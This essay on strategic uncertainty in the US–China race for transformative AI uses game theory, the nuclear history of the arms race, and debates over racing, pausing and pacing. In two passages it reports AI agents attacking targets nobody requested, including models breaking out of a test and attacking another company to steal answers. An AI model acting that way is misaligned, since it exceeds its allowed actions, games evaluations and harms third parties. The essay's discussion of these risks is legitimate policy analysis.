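# Strategic uncertainty and coordination in the race to develop transformative AI

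## What the race is and what its participants do not know

The race to develop transformative AI is a competition to build artificial intelligence that would change the economy and the distribution of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. It is mainly between companies in the United States and China and between the two countries' governments. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI by its effects alone, so a system that lacked many human abilities could still qualify, for instance by greatly speeding up scientific research. Superintelligence is a narrower idea, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted by Karnofsky, defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. President Trump's "Super Intelligence" is the name he officially gave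 to AI in general in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 percent or more. Ten years later Anthropic, a leading developer, wrote that it expected such systems to arrive by 2028.

Anthropic's main American rivals are OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX. The best-known Chinese developer is DeepSeek, whose cheap model startled American commentators in 2025. The US government has mostly urged its companies on. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized the terms the government offered them in September 2026 as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

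Competition might make developers less careful. Testing a model and correcting its faults takes time, staff and computing power. A company that delays a product to do this work bears the whole cost of the delay, while a catastrophe, such as the loss of human control over AI systems, would harm every competitor, whoever caused it. Each company therefore has reason to take less care than all of them together would want. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He also thinks competition can encourage companies to take more care. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over, after which those companies took more interest in the practice. His evidence is his own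 firm's experience, and he grants that the pressure to take less care is "very real".

In this debate, "racing" means developing AI as fast as possible, "pacing" means developing it no faster than safety work allows, and "pausing" means stopping for a time. Amodei wants pacing but rejects a pause, and says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

### Two contests under one name

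Companies compete for customers, staff and capital. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash", and pointed out that Anthropic was winning it while its chief executive was calling for a slower pace. These rivals also do business with one another. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres. The American companies are also subject to the same government, which could require all of them to pass the same tests.

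States compete for military and economic power with no authority above them. Anthropic's account of 2028 describes two scenarios for this contest. In one, the United States has kept its advantage in computing power and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, the United States has failed to tighten its controls and Chinese firms have caught up.

People often conflate the commercial and international contests. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, argues against the familiar claim that "if we don't build it, then they will", in which "they" may be DeepMind, OpenAI or China. The distinction matters because a remedy for the commercial contest can fail in the international one. A law that slowed every American company equally would leave none of them at a disadvantage to the others, but it would not bind DeepSeek, so fear of China becomes an argument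 against the law. Amodei's plan treats the contests separately. Each company would first admit outside evaluators. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits, with government help where the law is an obstacle, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as possible.

### What the competitors do not know

In game theory, strategic uncertainty is a player's uncertainty about what the other players will choose to do. *Robustness to Strategic Uncertainty* (Andersson, Argenton and Weibull, 2010) contrasts it with structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the game itself: who the players are, what they can do and what each outcome is worth to them. Competitors in AI face both kinds, and strategic uncertainty in a wider sense covers both. Five of these unknowns matter most.

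The participants do not know how dangerous the technology is. Amodei and Musk have each put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". Incidents so far are consistent with either view. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but Amodei concluded that a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned with its makers' intentions, could have done catastrophic harm. He also argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build the technology. If he is right, the speed of the race affects how great the danger is.

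No one knows how much the winner would gain, either. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that being months behind "could mean being permanently left behind". He believed a lead could give its holder a decisive advantage, one large and lasting enough to dominate all rivals. Coming second is much less harmful if rivals can copy a breakthrough within months. It is also less harmful if the winner is merciful. One reader of the philosophy teacher's post replied that a victorious rival would be unlikely to wipe out the loser and might share many of its values.

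Rivals' progress is hard to see from outside. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Amodei called China second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it. *America First*, a commentary from the same year, starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model (one at the leading edge) and considers whether the United States could therefore slow down alone. Estimates of the gap differ, and people can misread even public evidence. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that many people had misread DeepSeek's low costs, because costs had been falling across the field for some time. He was then arguing for export controls, so he was not a neutral observer, but the episode shows how one published model can shift opinion about who is ahead.

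Rivals' aims are also hard to read. Berkowitz reported that when Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya took it as a case for concentrating "enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". The problem is worse between states because their aims can change. Writing about arms, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the standard treatment, that leaders who are content with the status quo cannot bind their successors to stay content. Even a government that knew what Beijing or Washington wanted today would have to guess what it will want over the next decade.

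Finally, participants do not know whether anyone who promised restraint would keep the promise. Berkowitz finds it hard to imagine companies holding back with so much money at stake, "especially if they're not sure competitors will do the same". Aschenbrenner thinks any treaty would be "extremely unstable", because a state could break it and use AI to speed up AI development, reaching superintelligence before the others could respond. This is strategic uncertainty in the narrow sense. The unknowns about the danger, the prize, and rivals' positions and aims are structural, because they determine what kind of game the competitors are playing.

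### A game that needs enforcement

A payoff table shows how each side's result depends on both sides' choices. Suppose A and B each decide whether to hold back or race, without knowing what the other will do. Racing lowers a side's own payoff by 2. A side that races alone also takes 4 from the other, but if both race, neither takes anything. These figures are double those that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives for building nuclear weapons, so that later sums come out as whole numbers. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

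| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A gets −2 by racing and −4 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, which makes it A's dominant choice, and the same is true for B. So both race and get −2, though both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both held back. This outcome is the table's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma.

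Trust does not help here, because A would still gain 2 by racing even if A were certain that B would hold back. An agreement can work only if something, such as a penalty, changes the payoffs. With these numbers, any penalty above 2 on whoever races is enough, because holding back then becomes the better choice whatever the other side does. A government can impose such a penalty on companies, but nobody is in a position to impose one on the United States or China. Jervis notes that racing also stops being the only rational choice if the players expect to meet again indefinitely. This offers little reassurance to anyone who believes in a decisive advantage, since a player who wins one may never have to play again.

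### A game that needs assurance

Now suppose that racing by either side creates some risk of a catastrophe, and that this risk is equivalent to a loss of 3 for each side, whoever caused it. Both sides' payoffs then fall by 3 in every cell except the one where both hold back.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −7, −1 |
| **A races** | −1, −7 | −5, −5 |

If B holds back, A now does better to hold back too (0 against −1). If B races, A still does better to race (−5 against −7). Neither choice is dominant, and the table has two Nash equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. Both sides prefer the first. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who eat well if they all stay at their posts to trap a stag but go without if one runs off after a rabbit. People disagree about how dangerous AI must be before the first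 table turns into the second.

In a stag hunt, a promise can hold without a penalty for breaking it, because a side that expects its rival to keep the promise prefers to keep it too. The payoffs in the table determine how confident each side must be. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, A's average payoff is −7(1 − *q*) from holding back and −*q* − 5(1 − *q*) from racing, so holding back is better only when *q* is above two thirds. A government that gave its rival a 50% chance of holding back would therefore race, even if both governments liked mutual restraint best. Andersson and colleagues show that in some games the slightest doubt about others can upset an equilibrium. Restraint in this stag hunt can withstand any doubt smaller than one in three.

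Doubts that large arise easily. *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes* (2022) asked participants to value taking part in a stag hunt and lotteries with the same possible payoffs, and found that most people were pessimistic about reaching the outcome they wanted. Jervis lists reasons why a hunter might expect another to give up the stag, even if both prefer it. The other man may not understand the situation, may be unable to resist a rabbit when he sees one, or may distrust some third member of the party. Voicing such suspicions makes matters worse, since a hunter who hears that others suspect him has more reason to leave first.

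A weak point in the stag hunt argument for a treaty is that it requires both sides to see the danger. If B thinks the risk of catastrophe is negligible, B's payoffs are those in the first table, and B will race whatever A does. Knowing this, A will race too. To be assured that B will hold back, A therefore needs some assurance that B believes the danger is real.

Decision-makers can also miss the better equilibrium by never considering it. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a memorandum for Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. He compared three cases: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. The comparison favored building. Jervis, who reprints the passage, observes that Nicholson left out the case in which neither side built, and that this strongly biased his analysis. The argument "If we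 don't build it, they will" leaves out the same case when applied to transformative AI.

### The security dilemma

According to Jervis, the loss from holding back alone, −7 in the second table, does the most to discourage restraint. A state can wait to see what its rival does if it would survive being cheated; otherwise it must act at the first ambiguous sign. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought that letting the Soviets build the bomb first made catastrophe "all but certain".

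In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe and lead them to respond. Jervis's example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet able to do that could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever the British intended. Jervis argues that the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when each side can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The second condition looks hard to meet with AI, since a model that can find software flaws in order to fix them can also find them in order to break in.

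The 2026 post *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* uses the idea to criticize Amodei, arguing that by stressing hostility to China he makes the spiral he says he fears more likely. The criticism is strong if Chinese leaders mainly want security. If they mean to dominate whatever Washington does, American restraint would not reassure them and might tempt them. The criticism therefore depends on Chinese leaders' aims, which outsiders find hard to read.

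### Four positions

People who take these uncertainties seriously still disagree about what to do. Some hold that the United States and its allies should stay ahead because they cannot count on rivals to show restraint and the consequences of coming second are too serious. Others want the competitors to agree to stop or slow down, arguing that nobody gains by winning a sufficiently dangerous race. A third camp favors deterrence, in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that comes close to a decisive advantage. Critics of the phrase "arms race" say it misdescribes the situation and that believing in a race can help start one.

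## The case for staying ahead

People who want the United States and its allies to stay ahead in AI seldom deny that the technology is dangerous, but they argue that no country can remove the danger by standing aside. They say that someone will build superintelligence and that whoever does so first will gain a decisive advantage. They consider agreements to hold back too easy to break, so they conclude that the more careful side should make sure it wins. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case at length in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024).

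American governments of both parties have accepted much of the case for staying ahead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the Biden administration decided to stop China from being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across all kinds of mental work, by restricting chips. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. President Trump cancelled Biden's safety-reporting rules in one of his first acts in office, as Arbel and Tokson (2026) recall in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, and six months later the White House published an AI Action Plan called "Winning the Race". The plan describes winning as "imperative", according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) in *Against racing to AGI*. In September 2026 the government was still telling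 companies to keep going and regulate themselves.

### The four premises

The evidence that someone will build transformative AI is mostly about money and industrial capacity. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded by pointing to the chief executive of Alibaba, who soon afterwards announced a plan for reaching superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Aschenbrenner thought China could catch up by building faster than the United States and stealing its algorithms. He noted that China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. *Counter-considerations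 on AI arms races* notes that people commonly make a stronger claim, that China would race whatever the United States did. The argument for racing needs this stronger claim, because if Chinese leaders are responding to American policy, an American decision to race is one of the things that would make China race.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide a decisive advantage by speeding up military research. Once AI can do the work of scientists, a country could run billions of AI scientists and, he thinks, make a century of military advances in under ten years. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage, even against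 a nuclear power, because better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would disable missiles, and robot factories would produce thousands of interceptors. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War.

Aschenbrenner thinks an AI treaty would be fragile because a country could gain so much by cheating. The arms agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could have escaped retaliation by secretly building more. A ban on all nuclear weapons would be much more fragile, because the first country to rebuild a few would have an enormous advantage. He thinks an AI treaty would resemble such a ban, since if a lead of a few months is decisive, a country could gain that lead by cheating for a few months. Anthropic,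 which would welcome a coordinated slowdown, accepts much of this argument. In a June 2026 report, quoted by Goldstein (2026) in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company wrote that developers can hide training runs far more easily than missile silos and that whoever continues during a pause "could inherit the lead".

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a 2026 post by Hunter Ash that gives another reason why nuclear treaties are a poor guide. A country can own nuclear weapons for decades without using them, and deterrence depends on that gap between building and use. Ash argues that superintelligence is different: "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." A country that honored a treaty would have nothing to retaliate with when its rival switched on a working system, and no time to build anything. Ash makes an exception if the chance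 of catastrophe is well above 50 percent, because cheating would then probably ruin the cheater too.

The philosophy teacher who wrote the post replies that a much lower chance can be enough, because the harm of losing doesn't affect whether a country gains by breaking a pause that its rival is keeping. That is correct, but Ash's fear still raises the confidence each side needs in the other. In the stag hunt set out earlier, a side that held back alone lost 7, and restraint made sense if the rival was more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. If that side lost 13 instead and the other payoffs stayed the same, the rival would have to be almost 90 percent likely to hold back.

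The last premise is that the more careful side should win. Aschenbrenner mainly worries about dictatorship, because robot police and soldiers would obey a ruler without question, so nobody could overthrow him and his values could last indefinitely. He admits that he does not know what China's leaders intend, but he thinks their record makes trusting them too risky. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies that share chips and deny them to adversaries. Unlike Washington, he also wants each member to make its own companies pass binding safety tests. A country can be freer than its rival without being more careful, and a democracy that refuses to regulate its developers for fear of slowing them down gives up some of the care that was supposed to justify its winning.

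### A lead as a margin for safety

Aschenbrenner also wants a large lead because it would give the leader time to pause. He expects that once AI systems begin to improve themselves, their makers will sometimes need to stop, perhaps for six months, to check that they can still control them. After a six-month pause, a country that had been two years ahead would still lead by 18 months, while one that had been two months ahead would be four months behind. The leader could also give up part of its lead by moving computing power from making models stronger to making them safer. Once an American victory was clear, he would have the United States offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the benefits of superintelligence if China accepted safety rules and limits on who else could have it.

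This is a better argument than the domination argument, since it appeals even to people who fear AI more than China. But a lead is only useful for safety if its holder knows how large it is, keeps it, and is willing to use it up by slowing down to make AI safer.

The early atomic age shows how a government can misjudge its lead. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945. In 1949, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an American intelligence report put the most likely date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1953 and the earliest possible date at 1950. The Soviets tested one in August 1949. A government that had planned to spend the years until 1953 on safety would have lost its lead within months of the report. American and British aircraft detected radioactive debris from the test, though some senior officials still refused to believe the evidence. Modern War Institute's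 *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that superintelligence is unlikely to leave a similar trace, and that neither side's intelligence services could be sure when a rival had crossed the threshold.

Theft could end a lead overnight. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that China could easily get into American laboratories, and that a one-hour call could pass on the most valuable ideas about algorithms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to take over the leading laboratories and expected a serious effort to secure them. In 2026, Dubach reviewed his forecasts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Commercial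 deals and looser export controls had taken the place of the security response Aschenbrenner had predicted.

Using the lead to improve safety may be even harder. Each month a leader devotes to safety gives its rival a month to catch up, and a government that built its lead out of fear will be reluctant to give any of it up. The decision to slow down also falls to individual companies, whose own leads may be much smaller than the country's. An American company might be two years ahead of every Chinese one but only two weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor, in which case it could not safely pause on its own. A rule binding all American companies would solve that problem, but asking them to police themselves would not.

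Roussel and colleagues modeled two states that each choose between pausing, which they treat as completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If one state is far enough ahead and a catastrophe would be bad enough, its best choice is to pause even while the other races. The state behind may still race, though, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake, and this would leave everyone exposed to the risk of catastrophe.

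Building the lead also leaves less time for safety work. If racing doubles the speed of progress, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Supporters of racing answer that safety research needs advanced models, both to study and to do some of the work, so slowing AI down slows safety research too. That may be true of technical research, but legislation and agreements between governments take time however good the models are. A country that uses its lead to work on safety has also switched from racing to pacing its AI development.

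### Whether being first is decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the race has a finishing line, meaning a step in AI progress at which the leader can dominate a rival one step behind. The argument for racing seems to depend on such a step. They find it more plausible that domination would take a very wide gap, such as step 30 against step 15. A gap that wide is hard to open when followers can steal the leader's model or train their own on its outputs, and when each further gain takes more chips and data than the last. A frightened rival might also sabotage the leader's data centres. Gradual progress would weaken Ash's argument too, because a country that caught its rival cheating would still have time to respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that none of this is conclusive. They only slightly lower their estimate of what a country gains by racing alone, but enough that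 racing is no longer the better response to every choice the rival could make.

Nuclear weapons are a more serious obstacle to domination. The political scientist James Fearon makes this argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny fraction of its wealth, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To escape this kind of deterrence, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of an enemy's weapons in one operation it could never rehearse, while the enemy hid, moved and added to them. Good missile defences would not be enough either, since a small bomb could be smuggled across a border the way drugs are. The Modern War Institute article adds that AI would help the side hiding weapons as well as the side looking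 for them, because the hiding side could use it to produce decoys and false images.

Aschenbrenner would reply that a superintelligence could solve these problems in ways nobody can foresee. Fearon thinks this argument undermines the case for racing, because if AI could do anything that physics allows, no country could trust even its own leaders with it.

Fearon's argument about conquest is convincing, but a lead in AI could still bring smaller gains. A country well ahead in AI might outgrow China, arm its neighbours and set the terms on which others trade, even if it could not invade. It might also dominate countries without nuclear weapons. These gains would be very valuable, but a nuclear-armed country that came second could expect to survive and perhaps catch up. A country would therefore lose less by holding back while a rival races, and would need less trust to do so.

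### Spreading the technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the United States is preparing for the wrong contest. In *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (RAND, 2025), he contrasts a sprint to AGI, which is how American security officials tend to see the competition, with a marathon to put AI to use throughout the economy. He told the South China Morning Post in the interview *China vs. USA* (2026) that success in the marathon depends on whether a country can get new technology from its best laboratories to small businesses in places like Iowa or Qinghai. The United States did not see productivity gains from electricity until four decades after the first dynamo. Ding welcomed the Trump administration's interest in adoption but thought its other policies had hurt adoption far more than that interest had helped.

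Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, apply the idea to armed forces. Technologies with many uses, such as electricity and computers, change warfare slowly and in many areas at once, and they most help armies backed by a strong civilian industry. Before the First World War, the Russian military funded electrical research, trained scientists and pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and too few skilled workers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans, who could read Russian marching orders, captured 100,000 men. To check whether general backwardness explained this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, a technology with few civilian uses, and found that Russia was much closer to Britain in that field. They acknowledge that a single case is limited evidence.

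They counted from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s and suggested that the largest military effects of AI might not arrive until around the 2050s. That estimate now looks slow because it assumes that people must do the adapting, and AI that can design a production line or write the software for a new weapon may do some of it. Some of the delay would remain. The US Navy took about 15 years to adopt radio fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea, and better technology would not have changed their minds. Fearon similarly argues that thousands of people still have to agree on how to build and use drone swarms, however brilliant the design.

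Some military uses of AI, however, hardly need to spread before they matter. In April 2026, according to Goldstein, Anthropic held back a model that could find more than ten thousand software flaws in networks thought to be highly secure. An attacker could use such a model at once, without building a factory or retraining an army. In Aschenbrenner's most extreme scenario, a lead of a few months is enough because the leader can use this kind of hacking to shut down a rival's forces. Ding's history is a good reason to doubt that AI will quickly produce a dominant army or economy, but it is less relevant to a sudden attack on computers.

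### What the nuclear monopoly achieved

Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, but it did not dominate the Soviet Union or even stop it from building one. An American proposal for international oversight of atomic energy had little chance amid the tensions of the early Cold War, according to Asterisk. An article in Dialogue Review describes a harsher idea, which was to build up the arsenal, threaten the Soviet Union with it and, if necessary, strike first. A contributor to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion of the period, thinks the government rejected preventive war because killing millions of people without a claim of self-defence would have been politically unacceptable. The option disappeared within a few years, once the Soviet Union could retaliate.

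The American nuclear monopoly brought influence. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) calls that influence unparalleled, but argues that the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than ever before. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of disaster between one in three and even.

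People disagree about how much more the United States could have done with its nuclear weapons in the 1940s. Its early bombs had yields of around 20 kilotons, and it had too few to cripple an industrial power. But it had few because it chose not to keep producing them at a wartime pace. A government set on domination might have chosen differently, so American restraint offers little reassurance about what a different government would do with superintelligence.

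The episode also raises a problem for the deal Aschenbrenner wants to offer China. He points to the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries gave up the bomb in return for help with peaceful atomic energy, as the one approach that has been shown to work. That regime has kept the number of nuclear powers small. But America's main rivals, the Soviet Union and China, already had the bomb when the treaty was signed in 1968, and it left them armed, whereas Aschenbrenner's deal would have to restrain the main rival.

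### Whether a short lead can last

The strongest reply to the nuclear comparison and to Ding is that AI systems already help to build their successors, which atomic bombs do not. If AI can do most AI research, each improvement speeds up the next, and a small lead in time can become a large lead in ability. If AI's ability, on some measure, doubles every year, a country six months ahead has about 1.4 times the ability of its rival. If self-improvement shortens the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead gives it 64 times the rival's ability. The rival will still reach the leader's current level six months later unless something stops it. For the lead to last, the leader must use those months to disable the rival's systems or otherwise prevent it from following the same path.

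Anthropic's report of June 2026 offers some evidence for the first half of this story, that AI is speeding up AI research. According to the figures Goldstein takes from it, a typical engineer at the company was producing eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, and AI was writing 80 percent of the company's code. The length of task that its models could complete reliably was doubling about every four months. These figures are not evidence that the leader is pulling away, because a rival with similar tools would speed up as well.

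Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a different difficulty. Very rapid AI self-improvement makes it more likely that no human will control the most powerful systems, in which case no developer would hold a decisive advantage. The leader therefore needs progress fast enough to leave its rival behind but slow enough for its own engineers to keep up.

Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a dispute between people who expect rivals to imitate breakthroughs quickly and people who expect catching up to become slower and more expensive. Tracking how long followers take to match each advance could narrow the disagreement. Aschenbrenner's case becomes stronger if that time grows as AI takes over more of the research, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's becomes stronger if it stays the same or shrinks. It would also help to know whether better algorithms become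 harder to find as the easy ones run out, and how well the leading companies can protect their models from theft.

It is harder to know in advance whether a lead in AI would be militarily decisive. Analysts can measure how long armed forces take to put new AI systems into service, and navies can test how well their own submarines stay hidden, but nobody can rehearse the destruction of another country's entire nuclear force, so a government could be ahead on every measure it had and still not know.

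## The case for agreeing to stop or slow down

Advocates of an agreement generally accept that some developers are trying to build superintelligence and that losing the race could be harmful. They add that a catastrophe would harm the winner along with everyone else, so a country could win the race and gain nothing. Some advocates propose a halt, which would forbid superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. Others propose pacing, which would let development continue but no faster than safety work allows. The two groups disagree mainly about how long that work will take. If it takes a year or two, slowing down might provide enough time, but if it takes decades, only a halt would.

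### A halt

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is both scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support. The ban would therefore still cover a system that experts considered safe if the public did not want it. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, but it does not specify how governments would enforce the ban.

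*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, presents a draft treaty. The treaty would halt AI development before AI could automate AI research, while leaving today's systems in use. It would last until researchers had solved the problem of alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, which might take decades.

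The United States and China would lead the coalition, since most frontier development happens there, and would be the first members of its governing council. Other countries could join in return for security and access to permitted AI, and the coalition could impose sanctions on those that refused. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

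They prefer a halt to regulation because a regulator would need to know what makes a superintelligence safe, and they think nobody does. A model's behaviour comes from training, not from instructions that engineers write line by line, so nobody can find a bad goal in the code and delete it. They also argue that a 10 percent chance of human extinction is far higher than the risks people accept elsewhere, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

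The treaty would have serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would give up useful inventions, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and some governments might abuse the powers the treaty gave them. They also say the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Their case is strong for anyone who accepts their estimate of the danger. A government that put the risk at one in a thousand might reasonably think the drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

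### Beliefs that count against racing

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, starts from two beliefs behind the American case for racing: that superintelligence would give its developer a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. It argues that anyone who holds these beliefs should expect a race to increase three dangers.

The first danger of a race is war between great powers. If Chinese leaders believe that an American superintelligence would leave them defenceless, they have reason to attack before it is finished. The second is loss of control, because a race leaves less time for safety work on a system powerful enough to defeat an army. The third is damage to liberal democracy, since whoever controlled such a system at home would hold power that courts and voters might be unable to check. Katzke and Futerman conclude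 that the competitors face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt.

This argument is a good reply to someone who expects the race to end in a safe American victory. It is less useful to a government whose rival is already racing, because racing is then the better response even in a stag hunt. It also has little force for people who doubt that superintelligence would be decisive, though they have less reason to race.

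Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues instead in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that no state can be confident of winning, and that more intelligence-gathering will not change this. New methods keep reducing the computing power that models need, which makes forecasts based on counting chips unreliable. States do not know what their rivals have stolen, either. In 2023 Americans discovered that a Chinese hacking operation, Volt Typhoon, had been inside critical US infrastructure for years. Even a state with better AI would not know how its weapons would perform against an enemy that was also using AI to adapt.

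Drexler thinks becoming confident of victory could be dangerous too, because the losing side might see the same evidence and take desperate measures. For example, it might explode a nuclear weapon high above the coast to destroy electronics, including data centres, without directly killing anyone, and gamble that its rival would not escalate.

He therefore recommends that rivals hedge by keeping their current positions while cooperating on ways to verify each other's claims, on safety standards, and on defensive technology. These steps would be useful whether the competition later eased or worsened. In the longer run, he expects AI to let countries produce defensive weapons in huge numbers and prove what a weapon can do without revealing how it works. Both would make it safer to stop competing.

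Hedging is attractive because a government can begin without trusting anyone. But Drexler acknowledges that his plan is compatible with an arms race in the near and medium term, so it would do little about a catastrophe that the race caused in those years. Uncertainty can also make a government race harder, because a state that is unsure of winning has reason to fear that its rival will win. That fear is a large part of Aschenbrenner's case.

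### An option to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* made a more modest proposal, arguing that the world should have the option to slow or briefly pause frontier development. Part of the evidence was a test in which each new model tries to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Anthropic's model made the code about three times faster. By April 2026, a newer model made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. People still chose the goal, and Anthropic found that its models remained much weaker than people at choosing what to work on.

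Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree in advance on what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would judge whether those conditions had been met. One company could stop immediately without such an agreement, but Anthropic thought that would mostly change which company was in the lead.

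Critics doubted Anthropic's motives. Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself asks rivals to slow down* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, who said that Anthropic wanted "the government to save us from... you". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, thought the company was promoting an option it did not plan to use, with a stock market listing in view. Anthropic's conditional promise is weak evidence either way. Such a promise commits a company to little while nobody can meet the condition, but a company that sincerely preferred mutual restraint and feared holding back alone would also make it. Whether Anthropic helps to build the means of verification would be better evidence.

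In July more than a thousand employees of rival companies made a similar request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked Washington to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to slow automated AI research. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that those he had spoken to "don't want a pause".

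The statement came soon after the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which AI models broke out of a test and attacked another company to steal the answers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He, too, now thought the industry might have to pace itself.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count of signatures from the day of publication. About 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Musk's company was the only conspicuous absence. The seniority of the signatories is more informative than these small percentages, which are hard to interpret because people who did not sign may have agreed but feared for their jobs, or may never have seen the letter.

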